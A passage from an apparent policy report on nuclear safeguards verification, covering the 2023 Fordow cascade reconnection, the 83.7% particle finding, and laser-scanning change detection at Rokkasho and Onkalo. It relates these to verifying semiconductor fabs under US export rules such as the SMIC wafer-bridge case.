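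Another weakness of the instrument is that uranium builds up on the inside of the pipe and gives off the same gamma rays as the gas, so specialists have to estimate the deposits' contribution and subtract it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has built a smaller successor that measures the gas and the deposits separately. PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (January 2026) described it as a prototype, with tests in the United Kingdom due to run for months while deposits formed.

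Load-cell monitoring has gone further, and the IAEA has used it since November 2020 at Georges Besse II, a very large French plant. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in detail. Every ten minutes, the operator's computers send the cylinder weights over a one-way link to isolated servers run by Euratom. Software then checks that the uranium going in balances the uranium coming out. If someone connected an undeclared feed cylinder, the balance would be off.

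The ten-minute interval was a compromise, because more frequent readings might have revealed commercial information or details about the centrifuges. Readings at this interval still provide far more data than two bits every six hours. The operator agreed to them, although the project took twelve years from the first discussions.

The IAEA has cut its inspection effort at the plant by 60%, measured in person-days. Part of this reduction depends on Euratom, which kept its own effort at the old level and maintains the equipment. Inspectors still make surprise visits, when they look over the cascade hall and check that the data from the operator's scales are genuine. The authenticity of these data was the weak point that had worried Goldston and colleagues.

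The cylinder station has taken longer to develop. It was still a prototype after nearly 13 years when *Longstanding Nuclear Safeguards Project Wraps up with a System Sendoff* (Brim, 2021) reported that it would go to Vienna for more tests.

Inspection robots are still a research project, although the idea is old. In 1982, during the Hexapartite talks, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States proposed a robot that would collect data inside a plant so that the inspector didn't have to enter. In a conference proposal, Goldston and Glaser imagined a swarm of small robots searching a very large centrifuge hall for undeclared cylinders. By 2024 the Princeton group had tested a neutron-detecting robot with a radioactive source in a laboratory. *Robotic and Remote Inspections for Nuclear Safeguards, Verification, and Beyond* (Glaser and Morimoto, 2024) also describes a version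 for arms control that would keep no measurements and report only pass or fail.

It is unclear whether any plant has adopted the port seals, hydrogen fluoride detectors or image-free cameras, the tools aimed most directly at repiping. Goldston has not become more confident. *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?* (Goldston, 2025) calls it "very difficult" to verify that enrichment is exclusively peaceful, and suggests that every state with a commercial plant might accept a modified version of the limits and monitoring in the Iran deal. When Iran connected two cascades in an undeclared way at Fordow in January 2023, inspectors found the change.

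## Fordow, January 2023: inspectors find two cascades connected in an undeclared way

The operator at Fordow changed the connection between two cascades, and inspectors needed five days to find the change. The Princeton team's rearranged plant was hypothetical, but this case was real, and the IAEA's reports date nearly every step. Iran was already openly making 60% enriched uranium there, so the inspectors were checking whether the cascades were connected as Iran had declared, not looking for secret HEU.

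### Two cascades, one of them adjustable

Fordow is a small plant on a site hardened against military strikes. The 2015 nuclear deal barred Iran from enriching uranium there, but Iran resumed in 2019, as Davenport recounts in *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress* (2023). By late 2022, Iran was running eight cascades there. Six used the IR-1, Iran's oldest production centrifuge, and two used the newer IR-6, with 166 machines in each.

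Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, cite Iran's claim that each IR-6 centrifuge can do 10 units of separative work a year, and estimate about 0.8 for the IR-1. At the claimed rate, the two IR-6 cascades together could do about 3,300 units a year, less than a thousandth of the capacity of the Princeton team's reference plant.

One of the two IR-6 cascades had what the IAEA calls modified sub-headers. Sub-headers are smaller pipes that carry gas within a cascade, and modified ones make the cascade easier to reconfigure. The IAEA cited a production line at Natanz with the same feature, which could run either as several cascades in parallel or as a single cascade.

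That choice greatly affects how enriched the product is. If each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.3, the round number used earlier, then seven stages take 5% uranium to about 25%, and fourteen take it to about 67%. An operator who could join two groups of seven stages end to end would need no new centrifuges to go from 25% to 67%, and perhaps no new pipes.

This weakens any check based on fixed piping. The IAEA's reports don't describe the hardware, but if valves switch the cascades between the two arrangements, the pipework is the same in both and a photograph album would match either. Hunt, and Walker and Goldston, had warned in general terms about this kind of flexibility.

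The IAEA had already run into the problem in June 2022, when Iran wrote that it intended to feed gas into one IR-6 cascade at Fordow. The IAEA asked which of the two cascades Iran meant and which declared mode of production it would use. On 18 June, inspectors found that it was the adjustable cascade. Iran then started a conditioning run, in which the operator recombines the enriched and depleted gas, but had not yet told the IAEA which mode would follow.

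In July, inspectors saw Iran feeding the cascade with uranium enriched to 5%, and Iran told them it planned to enrich it to 20%. Western diplomats had worried about the sub-headers because they allowed a quicker switch to higher enrichment, according to The Business Standard's *Iran escalates enrichment with adaptable machines at Fordow, IAEA reports*. The IAEA could not tell from the pipes what the cascade was for, so it depended on Iran to declare how the cascade would run.

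### The sequence of events

In autumn 2022, the IAEA listed three declared modes of operation for Fordow, none of which enriched uranium above 20%. Iran added a fourth in November. The main dates come from the IAEA's report of 1 February 2023 and two of its reports from November 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2022 | The IAEA examines an updated questionnaire, in which Iran declares that the two IR-6 cascades can run as a connected pair and turn 5% uranium into 60% |
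| 22 November | Inspectors verify that the pair is running in this mode |
| 25 November | The IAEA tells Iran that it will inspect Fordow more often and more intensively |
| 16 January 2023 | Inspectors make an unannounced visit. Later that day, by Iran's account, the operator changes the connection |
| 21 January | Inspectors make another unannounced visit and find the change |
| 22 January | Inspectors take environmental samples during a monthly check |
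| 23 January | The IAEA writes to Iran that the undeclared change is inconsistent with its safeguards agreement |
| 25 January | Iran supplies a new questionnaire, and inspectors compare it with the plant |

Even the November declaration came late. Iran's letter reached the IAEA on 19 November, and the two cascades were producing uranium enriched to 60% by 22 November. The IAEA reminded Iran that it had to report such changes far enough in advance for inspectors to adapt their procedures.

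The date of the last step is slightly uncertain. The IAEA's quarterly report of 28 February 2023 gives 25 February as the date the new questionnaire arrived, but the earlier report, written before then, already mentions one. Iran probably submitted a second update, which also covered the centrifuges planned for the plant's other wing, though the later report could be mistaken.

### What had changed in the hall

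On 21 January the operator was still feeding uranium enriched to 5% into the two cascades and drawing off uranium enriched to 60%, as declared. But the cascades were connected in a way that the IAEA called "substantially different" from the one declared in the questionnaire. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog warns on covert Iran centrifuge changes* (2023) noted that the IAEA did not explain what kind of change this was.

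According to two footnotes in the later quarterly report, the 60% product came out of the ordinary cascade in November, but out of the cascade with the modified sub-headers after the change. Iran had apparently reversed the order, so that the adjustable cascade did the last part of the enrichment. It would be more useful in that position if the operator ever wanted to enrich above 60%.

The declared material going in and coming out was the same before and after the change. An enrichment monitor on the feed and product headers would have given normal readings, and a balance of cylinder weights could have looked normal. Comparing the plant with its declared design revealed this change, which those measurements might not have detected.

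The IAEA hasn't said publicly whether the inspectors noticed the pipes, the valves or something on the operator's displays. To recognize the change, they needed an earlier description of the layout, and they had one because other visits two months before had confirmed which cascade fed which. Without that record, they would have seen two connected IR-6 cascades making 60% uranium, which broadly matched what Iran had declared.

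A declaration for a fab would need similar detail. If a questionnaire recorded only that two production areas could exchange wafers, inspectors would have no grounds to object when the owner changed which area did the final steps, or joined two buildings with a wafer bridge.

### Why it took five days

Inspectors were at Fordow on 16 January, and Iran said it made the switch after they left. The date rests on Iran's account, but if Iran had made the switch earlier, the inspectors would have missed it that day.

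The operator therefore had the entire gap between two visits, the longest delay this schedule allowed. The IAEA didn't accuse Iran of waiting for the inspectors to leave, but an operator who wanted to hide something would wait, so a planner should assume a delay of the full gap rather than half of it.

Five days is quick by the standards of ordinary safeguards. If inspectors made 12 random visits a year, the upper end of Boyer's range for plants of this size, the chance of at least one visit in any five days would be about 15%. With 4 visits a year, it would be about 5%. The IAEA had stepped up its inspections at Fordow only because Iran had begun making 60% uranium there in November.

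Detection might have been even quicker a few years earlier, when the 2015 deal gave inspectors daily access to Iran's enrichment plants on request. From February 2021 they still had regular access, but no longer daily access on request, according to the IAEA's May 2023 report.

Fordow would have produced little material during the delay. Iran estimated that the plant had made 18.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60% from the start of production in late November to 11 February. That is about 0.23 kg a day, so five days' production would contain roughly half a kilogram of uranium-235, or 2% of a significant quantity.

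At the Princeton reference plant, a rearranged unit making 17 significant quantities a month would produce almost three in the same five days. How often inspectors need to visit therefore depends on the plant's output, and they can't simply apply Fordow's record to a large commercial plant. A fab would allow more time between visits. If inspectors came every five days, a wafer started just after one visit would be only about 5% of the way through its three-month production by the next.

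### Article 45 and Iran's account

In its letter of 23 January, the IAEA told Iran that failing to declare the new connection before making it was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which concerns changes to a plant's design. Iran was not applying modified Code 3.1, the stricter rule on early notice, and disagreed with the IAEA about whether it had to. The finding didn't depend on that disagreement, because Article 45 is part of the agreement itself.

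Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, attributed the IAEA's report to "a mistake by an inspector" and said the issue was practically resolved, Davenport reported. His spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said that an inspector had inadvertently reported an undeclared change and had realised the error after hearing Iran's explanation, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran says UN watchdog inspector made centrifuge report error*.

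This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's account, in which Iran itself gave 16 January as the date of the switch and then submitted a questionnaire that reflected the new mode. Grossi also repeated the finding in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), dated 4 March, describing a significant change made without advance notice, contrary to Iran's obligations.

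Iran may have thought that its November declaration of a connected pair of cascades covered connecting them in either order. The IAEA clearly took the narrower view that the declared mode included how the two cascades were joined. If Iran did think that, the two disagreed about how specific a declaration has to be, and a fab owner could raise the same dispute over almost any change of tools or routes.

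Enforcement was mild. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States criticised Iran in a joint statement, arguing that missing notifications made timely detection harder. On 23 February, Iran agreed to a further increase in inspections at Fordow. But it didn't have to restore the old connection, and once it had declared the new arrangement, the change was no longer a discrepancy. Inspectors found the two cascades running in the new arrangement in late February and again in May.

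### The particles at 83.7%

The day after they found the new connection, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the operator samples the plant's product. Laboratory analysis found particles of uranium enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to weapons-grade and far above the declared 60%. Bloomberg first reported the result on 18 February, about four weeks after the sampling.

Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred while it was starting to produce uranium enriched to 60% in November, or while staff were replacing a feed cylinder. The second explanation is physically plausible. When the feed stops for a while, the centrifuges keep separating the gas already inside them, and the gas at the product end can become more enriched than usual.

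The jump from 60% to 83.7% was still large, equivalent to four or five extra stages under the same assumption of a factor of 1.3 per stage. Such spikes can happen by accident, but TimesLIVE (2023) described this one as relatively large.

A particle shows that some gas reached a certain enrichment, but not how much gas or when. Inspectors therefore went back on 26 February and sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November. Its contents were enriched to no more than the declared 60%, so any richer gas that had gone into it was too little to raise the mixture above that level. The sample couldn't rule out that some richer gas had gone elsewhere.

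After several meetings and a review of Iran's operating data, the IAEA wrote on 30 March that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60%. It needed the annual stocktaking to confirm that none had gone missing. Inspectors carried out the stocktaking that spring and were still evaluating the results at the end of May.

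The wording is cautious, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2023), an American research group, complained that the IAEA had given no details of its findings. It also noted that the adjustable cascade was central to both incidents. Nobody has publicly shown that the new connection caused the spike, and both of Iran's explanations attribute it to other moments.

Inspectors needed the layout check to find that the cascades had changed places, and the samples to find gas enriched to 83.7%. The IAEA said that the events "clearly indicate" its ability to detect changes in the operation of Iran's nuclear plants, as quoted by Egypt Independent. That is fair for Fordow in early 2023, when inspectors' visits were days apart, but one success can't show how many changes they might have missed, there or anywhere else.

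### When the visits stopped

The incident led to better IAEA monitoring for a while. In late April and early May 2023, technicians installed an enrichment monitor at Fordow for the first time, according to the IAEA's May 2023 report on Iran's safeguards agreement. The installation was part of a set of voluntary measures Iran had accepted in March.

Iran changed the same two cascades again on 5 December 2024, when it began feeding them uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%, so they could produce significantly more 60% uranium. The IAEA reported the new feed the next day. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA December 6 2024 Iran Update* (2024) describes this change and notes that the adjustable sub-headers would let Iran alter the output quickly.

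On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, including Fordow. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) gives a think tank's estimate of the losses at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran hasn't let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. Nuclear sites were attacked again in a second war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

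By November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for about a year and a half. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had visited only Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power plant, in the latest quarter. Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to the uranium, some of which was close to weapons-grade.

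Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. Inspectors have no baseline for the plant because nobody had checked the declaration against the building itself.

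The two sides disagree about who is to blame. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible would blame the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained and accused Iran of stonewalling. The IAEA has suggested Iran could start with "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

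The owner of a strategically important fab might make the same argument as Iran. A verified map of a plant is useful to anyone who wants to bomb it, so a state that expects an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it isn't cheating. The IAEA can't distinguish that motive from concealment without going in.

If inspectors return to Fordow, their earlier description of the two IR-6 cascades will be of little use because the hall has been bombed. They would have to start again by recording whatever is there. The IAEA faced a smaller version of this problem in 2023, about a year after it removed its cameras from Iran's centrifuge workshops at Iran's request. It concluded that it would need a new baseline, and that even this would leave considerable uncertainty about what Iran had made while the workshops were unmonitored.

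## Laser scanning at Rokkasho and Onkalo: recording a plant in 3D and finding what moved

Inspectors who have to record a plant from scratch can now use a laser scanner instead of relying on photographs and sketches. The scanner can measure the positions of a huge number of points in a room within minutes, and software can compare them with a scan from a later visit. The IAEA began using the method around 2002 at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Since 2014 inspectors have also used it at Onkalo, a network of tunnels in Finland where spent fuel will be buried. Neither site has centrifuges, but both show roughly how small a change inspectors can find and how much work it takes.

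### From a laser beam to a model

The scanner sends out a laser beam and detects the light that bounces back. If the round trip takes time t, the surface is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Light returns from a wall 10 metres away after about 67 nanoseconds. To measure distance to a millimetre by timing alone, the scanner would have to time the light to about 7 trillionths of a second. Many scanners therefore vary the brightness of the beam in a regular pattern and measure how far the returning pattern lags behind the outgoing one.

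The scanner also records the direction of the beam as it sweeps around the room. The distance and two angles give the position of each point, and the points together form a point cloud. The scanner at Rokkasho could record a room in less than five minutes with an accuracy of about 1 mm, according to the 2009 workshop report by Durst and colleagues. Its range was 50 metres at first and later 80.

Scanned points get sparser with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.04° apart, they land 7 mm apart on a wall 10 metres away and 35 mm apart at 50 metres, where the scan could miss a thin tube. The beam also stops at the first solid surface, so every vessel and pipe casts a shadow in which the scanner records nothing. Inspectors cover these shadows by scanning again from other positions.

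Each scan has its own coordinates, centred on the scanner's position, so software has to align the scans. A common method pairs each point p in one scan with the nearest point q in another, then finds the rotation R and shift t that minimise the sum of the squared distances, |Rp + t − q|². It repeats both steps until the scans stop moving relative to each other.

The merged result becomes the reference model, the baseline for later visits. Jung, Lebrun and colleagues advise in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* that it be as complete and accurate as possible, because every later comparison depends on it. Inspectors first check the model against the operator's drawings or computer design, and can measure a pipe's diameter or a vessel's height on the screen. Without this check, an undeclared pipe already in the plant when it is scanned would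 become part of the baseline.

### Finding a change

On a later visit, inspectors scan the area again, and software aligns the new scan with the reference model. They don't need to put the scanner in the same place or even use the same model of scanner. This is an advantage over photographs, which are hard to compare unless the photographer stands in nearly the same spot.

For each point in the new scan, the software calculates the distance to the nearest point in the reference. It colours the point red if the distance is above a threshold that the inspector sets. The inspector then looks at the red areas and finds out what happened there.

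A removed object is harder to find this way than an added one. If someone removes a pipe, the beam hits the wall behind it. If the reference already includes that wall, the new points match it and nothing turns red. To find the missing pipe, the software also has to look for reference points that have no match in the new scan, ignoring places the new scan didn't reach.

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose someone moves a pipe 15 mm sideways between visits. Each scan has a typical error of 1 mm per point, and aligning the two scans adds a typical error of 3 mm. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical error in the measured displacement is √(1² + 1² + 3²), or about 3.3 mm. An inspector who wanted few false alarms might set the threshold at three times that, or about 10 mm, which would usually catch the 15 mm shift but miss one of 5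 mm.

Even the 15 mm shift would turn only about half of the visible surface red. The two edges of the pipe would be well away from the old surface, but the middle, facing the scanner, would be only about 2 mm from it. If someone slid the pipe along its own length, only the ends and fittings could show a change.

Averaging 400 points would cut the random scanner error by a factor of 20, but the alignment error would remain at 3 mm because it moves all the points in that part of the room together. Alignment errors also tend to grow with distance. A rotation error of 0.02° puts a pipe 20 metres away 7 mm out of place in the scan.

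If the inspector lowered the threshold to a little over 4 mm, scanner noise alone would produce about 2,700 false red points per million. These would mostly be isolated specks, which software can filter out. Alignment errors would cause more trouble because they could turn a whole wall red, as a real change would.

The Rokkasho scanner's software could detect changes of about 1 cm or less. Durst and colleagues show it detecting changes to a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which staff handle nuclear material through built-in gloves.

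### Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, separating out the plutonium. Much of the equipment stands in process cells, shielded rooms that become too radioactive to enter once the plant starts working. Inspectors therefore had to check the pipes and vessels during construction.

Construction began in 1996. For the first six years inspectors worked with tape measures, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. These worked well enough for walls and basements but much less well for cells crammed with pipework. The IAEA's project office for the plant asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) in Ispra, Italy, for something better, and the JRC adapted a commercial surveying scanner.

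From about 2002, inspectors used a laser scanner to record the process cells and their equipment. They scanned in the cells, then compared the results with the design drawings at their office in the plant. Durst and colleagues call the scanner invaluable and report that even a partly blocked scan captured more detail than an inspector could by looking and drawing.

The work was still slow. Merging the scans of a crowded cell took longer than expected, and it was very difficult if the inspector hadn't recorded the scanner's position for each scan. Builders worked around the clock, so scaffolding and tarpaulins often blocked the beam. Many inspectors also lacked the training to read the engineering drawings, so they couldn't tell whether a scanned pipe was in the right place.

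Johnson and Ehinger (2010) explain in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that the IAEA could not check every relevant feature of the plant. Inspectors set priorities, checking all features of some kinds and only a small random sample of others. Their biggest difficulty was making sure nobody changed a cell after they verified it, so they rechecked cells at random just before the builders closed them permanently.

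The scanner recorded only exterior surfaces. To check the inside of a vessel, inspectors still had to look into it and take photographs or make sketches. They also had to know how its instrument readings corresponded to the volume of liquid it held. The IAEA took part in calibrating nearly 100 vessels and watched three complete calibration runs for the most important ones.

Secrecy limited what the IAEA could do with the scans. They were almost as detailed as photographs, and the operator and the Japanese authorities made sure that inspectors didn't take a hard disk back to Vienna. All the analysis took place at the plant. Durst and colleagues expected the same concern to limit the use of scanners elsewhere.

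A more basic problem was that some of the scanned areas were radioactively contaminated by 2010, and Johnson and Ehinger wrote that the scanner still needed modifications before inspectors could take it back in. The IAEA had an excellent baseline for these cells but could not make the second scan. In a fab, people can enter the cleanroom at any time if the owner lets them.

The IAEA scanned few other plants this way. In 2009 it had only three of these scanners, one of them permanently at Rokkasho, and a new one cost $150,000 to $200,000. About 40 of the agency's 250 inspectors had learned to use the scanner, and as many as ten of those had since left. Hall and Duchene (2015), in *New Tools for Facility Change Detection through 3D-Sensing for IAEA Safeguards*, still described the scanner's use as limited because the equipment was cumbersome and too expensive.

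### Onkalo

Onkalo is on the island of Olkiluoto, where the waste company Posiva has dug several kilometres of tunnels about 450 metres down. The Finnish nuclear safety regulator gave the project a favourable safety assessment in 2026 (Nuclear News, *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment*, 2026), but in August Posiva was still waiting for an operating licence. Inspectors have therefore been building their record before any spent fuel goes underground. They will not be able to measure the fuel again once it is buried, so they need to know that there are no undeclared tunnels through which someone could remove it.

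*A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten years of inspectors' laser scanning. After Posiva excavates a section of tunnel, inspectors record it with a high-precision scanner that stands still while it measures, then add the section to a 3D model of the tunnels excavated so far. To recheck a section later, they walk through it with a mobile scanner and compare the result with the model.

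The JRC also developed a mobile version, a laser scanner mounted on a backpack. It makes about half a million measurements a second and is accurate to two centimetres, a JRC researcher told Euronews' *Nuclear inspection* (2018). The stationary scanners are accurate to millimetres. Surveyors in other fields similarly use stationary scanners for precise measurements and mobile ones to map large areas (Křemen, 2024).

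*Sensor Tracking and Mapping (STeAM)* (Sanchez Belenguer, Taddei and colleagues, 2018) explains how the backpack tracks its position without satellite signals, which don't reach underground. It takes 12 scans a second. If there is no earlier map, the software aligns each scan with the one before, and small errors add up to a drift. When the inspector returns to a place already visited, the software recognises it, calculates the drift and corrects the rest of the route.

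If inspectors already have a reference map, the software aligns every new scan directly with it, so drift is less likely to build up. A tablet shows the result as the inspector walks, with unchanged surfaces in green and changes in red. In one tunnel, a fire door built after the reference scan appears in red against green rock. In the Euronews demonstration, researchers compared experimental data with a map made several years earlier, and the software flagged a new tunnel and a new door. These were large, known changes, so this was a fairly easy test.

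People walking past leave trails of points in a mobile scan. The software removes these trails by checking whether later scans still find a surface in the same place. This works well for people who keep moving, but it can't remove a parked vehicle, which stays still during the scan just as a new wall would.

The backpack probably saves a lot of time, since nobody has to set up a tripod every few metres. In 2015, shortly before the backpack's first planned use in an inspection, the JRC's Erik Wolfart told LIDAR Magazine that a job that had taken eight inspectors a week with stationary scanners would take two people a day. If a week means five working days, that is a cut from 40 person-days to 2. The figure was a forecast, Wolfart didn't name the site, and the article's author was a sales director at the company that made the sensor.

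Faster scanning requires a higher threshold. If the typical error is 2 cm, a threshold of three times that would be 6 cm, and the pipe that moved 15 mm in the earlier example would not show up. A new pipe crossing open space would still turn red if enough beams hit it, because its surface would be far from anything in the reference. The same pipe fixed against a wall might not turn red if it was less than 6 cm thick.

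This matters little at Onkalo, where inspectors are looking mainly for new tunnels and openings. A precise baseline and quick, coarser checks suit a site where the important changes are large. In a cascade hall, even a narrow pipe could join two cascades, so inspectors would need either the slower scanner or a second look at suspicious places.

### Centrifuge halls

Public sources do not show inspectors using a laser scanner inside a centrifuge hall. The closest case is a trial described in *Combining Measurements with Three-Dimensional Laser Scanning System and Coded Aperture Gamma-Ray Imaging* (2011). Researchers took a laser scanner and a gamma-ray camera into a working plant that held uranium at several enrichment levels, and produced a 3D model with the radioactive sources marked. The published summary does not say that the plant had centrifuges.

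Durst and colleagues propose a cheaper way to improve on the reference photographs used in cascade halls. Inspectors would digitise the photographs at the plant, take new ones from the same positions, and use software to highlight the differences. Idaho National Laboratory tested this by slightly altering a copy of a Urenco brochure photograph of a large centrifuge plant. The software found changes that were nearly invisible to the naked eye. Because both images came from the same photograph, the test left out most of the differences in camera position and lighting that inspectors would face in a real hall.

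Software could also build a 3D model from ordinary photographs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *An Evaluation of Three Dimensional Scene Reconstruction Tools for Safeguards Applications* (2023) mentions an inspector reviewing such a model at an enrichment plant, but only as a possible use.

Secrecy is the most likely reason for the gap, because a laser scan would record the dimensions of every casing and pipe to the millimetre. Keeping the data at the plant, as at Rokkasho, would partly address that concern.

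A scan would also miss some of the changes that matter most in these halls. If Iran reconnected the cascades at Fordow by moving pipes, a scan could have shown exactly which pipes had moved. But if it only switched valves, the scan might have shown a handle in a new position, or nothing if the moving parts were inside a housing.

### What a scan of a cleanroom would register

No one has published an inspection scan of a fab cleanroom, so any assessment has to rely on how the scanners have performed elsewhere. That record is encouraging for large equipment, because many tools are metres across and a threshold of 6 cm would be more than enough to detect that one had appeared, disappeared or moved to another bay.

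| Change in the fab | Would a scan register it? |
|---|---|
| A tool added, removed or moved | Yes, if the beam can reach that part of the bay |
| New overhead track, or a bridge to another building | Yes, if inspectors scan the ceiling and the outer walls |
| A new doorway, or a hole in a wall or floor | Yes, unless a panel covers it |
| An extra process chamber attached to a tool | Probably, if it changes the tool's outer shape |
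| A tool replaced by another model in the same casing | Probably not |
| Lots taking a different route along the same tracks | No |
| A different set of reticles | No |
| New software, recipes or chamber settings | No |

No improvement in the scanner's accuracy would help with the last three rows. Reticles travel in closed pods, and their patterns have features measured in tens or hundreds of nanometres. A scanner accurate to a millimetre would be at least a thousand times too coarse to read them, even outside the pod. A scanner also can't record software or settings, because they have no physical shape.

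A scan could also seem complete when it isn't. Fabs usually have a raised floor, with pumps, pipes and power supplies on a level below it, and more equipment above the ceiling. Inspectors would have to scan these spaces separately, or they could miss a new gas line or a passage to another building. Glass and polished metal would also cause errors, because a laser can pass through glass and bounce off polished metal, creating points in the scan where there is no surface.

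The time required seems manageable. In a cleanroom of 200 by 100 metres with 20 aisles, each 100 metres long, inspectors placing a stationary scanner every 10 metres would need 200 scans. At five minutes each, that is about 17 hours of scanning, plus the time to move the scanner and merge the results. A person wearing a backpack scanner would walk two kilometres, which takes a little over an hour at half a metre a second. Inspectors could reasonably make the slow scan once, as a baseline, and repeat the quick one at each visit. The rows of similar tools might cause errors in the alignment software, so inspectors would probably want a few fixed markers at positions they had already measured.

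The owner would want to know that the scanner didn't shed particles or disturb the lithography. Inspectors could do the baseline scan during installation, before production starts, when the aisles are also emptier. Given the scaffolding at Rokkasho, they should wait until the builders have cleared their equipment away.

Harmless changes would be the main nuisance once the fab was running. The software could remove moving staff and transport vehicles from the scan, but it would still flag a stationary pod, a maintenance cart or an open tool panel. If a fab had 500 tools and 5% of them were open or had a cart beside them during a visit, inspectors would have to check 25 harmless alarms along with any real change. They could raise the threshold or ignore objects as small as a cart, which should still catch an added lithography scanner but might miss an added chamber. A list of declared maintenance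 would help them sort the alarms, but as at an enrichment plant, the operator could use a false entry to explain away a real change.

Fab owners would object to a millimetre-accurate model of their production line at least as strongly as the operator at Rokkasho did. The JRC's software offers a possible compromise, because it can merge all the points within a cube of a chosen size into one. With 10 cm cubes, the model would show where each tool stood but blur its fittings. Inspectors would have to keep the full-resolution data under seal at the fab, or delete it if the owner insisted, and settle for finding only larger changes. Even the blurred model would let a competitor count the tools and recognise many types from their size and shape, which is enough to estimate how many wafers the fab can make.

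## US export rules for declared fabs: joined buildings, installed tools and yearly confirmations

A laser scan could reveal a new bridge between two fab buildings, but inspectors would also need a rule for deciding whether the bridge mattered. The United States wrote such a rule in December 2024 as part of its export controls on chipmaking tools. These controls are the closest thing in operation to a system for holding a declared fab to its declared use. The US government can attach conditions to tool sales without a treaty because Chinese fabs buy many tools that American companies make or that depend on American technology.

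The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the export rules. They depend largely on whether a fab makes "advanced-node" chips, which BIS defines by technical thresholds for processors and memory. Exporters need a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if they know it will be used to make chips at a Chinese facility that produces advanced-node chips. A fab that makes only older kinds of chip faces far fewer restrictions. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence.

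A fab's owner therefore has a strong reason to say that the fab makes only older chips, and exporters have to decide whether to believe the owner.

### The bridge at SMIC

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes phone processors and AI accelerators for the electronics company Huawei. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (October 2024) that a "wafer bridge" joined two SMIC fabs. An automated overhead track could carry wafers from one to the other, so for production purposes the two buildings were one fab.

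US rules treated SMIC's two joined buildings differently. One was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic for AI chips. According to its declared use, the other ran only older processes, and it could freely import tools that are useful for both kinds of chip. SMIC could use one of these tools for AI chips by sending a batch of wafers across the bridge for processing and then bringing it back. The tool would never leave the building named in the paperwork, so an inspector who checked only its location would find nothing wrong.

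Patel and colleagues did not show that any restricted wafers had crossed the bridge. They asked whether readers believed that nothing was being shared, which is a fair question but not evidence. Their article includes no reply from SMIC, and no other public source appears to confirm that the bridge exists. Chipmakers elsewhere also link neighbouring buildings to share tools, so SMIC could have had an ordinary reason to build one.

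Inspectors at Fordow had an earlier record to compare with, but no outside body had a verified record of which tools stood where in the SMIC buildings or how wafers moved between them.

### When two buildings count as one

Five weeks after the article appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that covers this situation. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight "red flags" to the bureau's guidance for exporters. A red flag is a sign that an item may be going to a forbidden user or use, and the exporter has to resolve it before going ahead with the sale. BIS didn't mention SMIC's bridge in the rule or say what had prompted the change.

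Each building normally counts as a separate "facility". Under Red Flag 27, however, if production can run across physically connected buildings and one of them makes advanced-node chips, exporters must suspect that the others do too. For example, if a company orders an etcher for a building that makes older chips, and a wafer bridge joins that building to an advanced fab, BIS treats the two as a single facility and the etcher needs a licence, unless the exporter can show that the destination building isn't producing advanced-node chips. The exporter asks BIS for an advisory opinion to settle the question.

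The bridge itself creates the presumption, so the government doesn't have to prove that restricted wafers crossed it. This makes the rule easier to apply, because a bridge is often visible from outside the site, while the wafers inside it are hidden.

However, the burden of proof falls on the exporter, which doesn't run the fab. A toolmaker's engineers may know one building well from installing equipment there, but they have no right to search the building next door or read the owner's production records. They would probably have to rely on the customer's documents.

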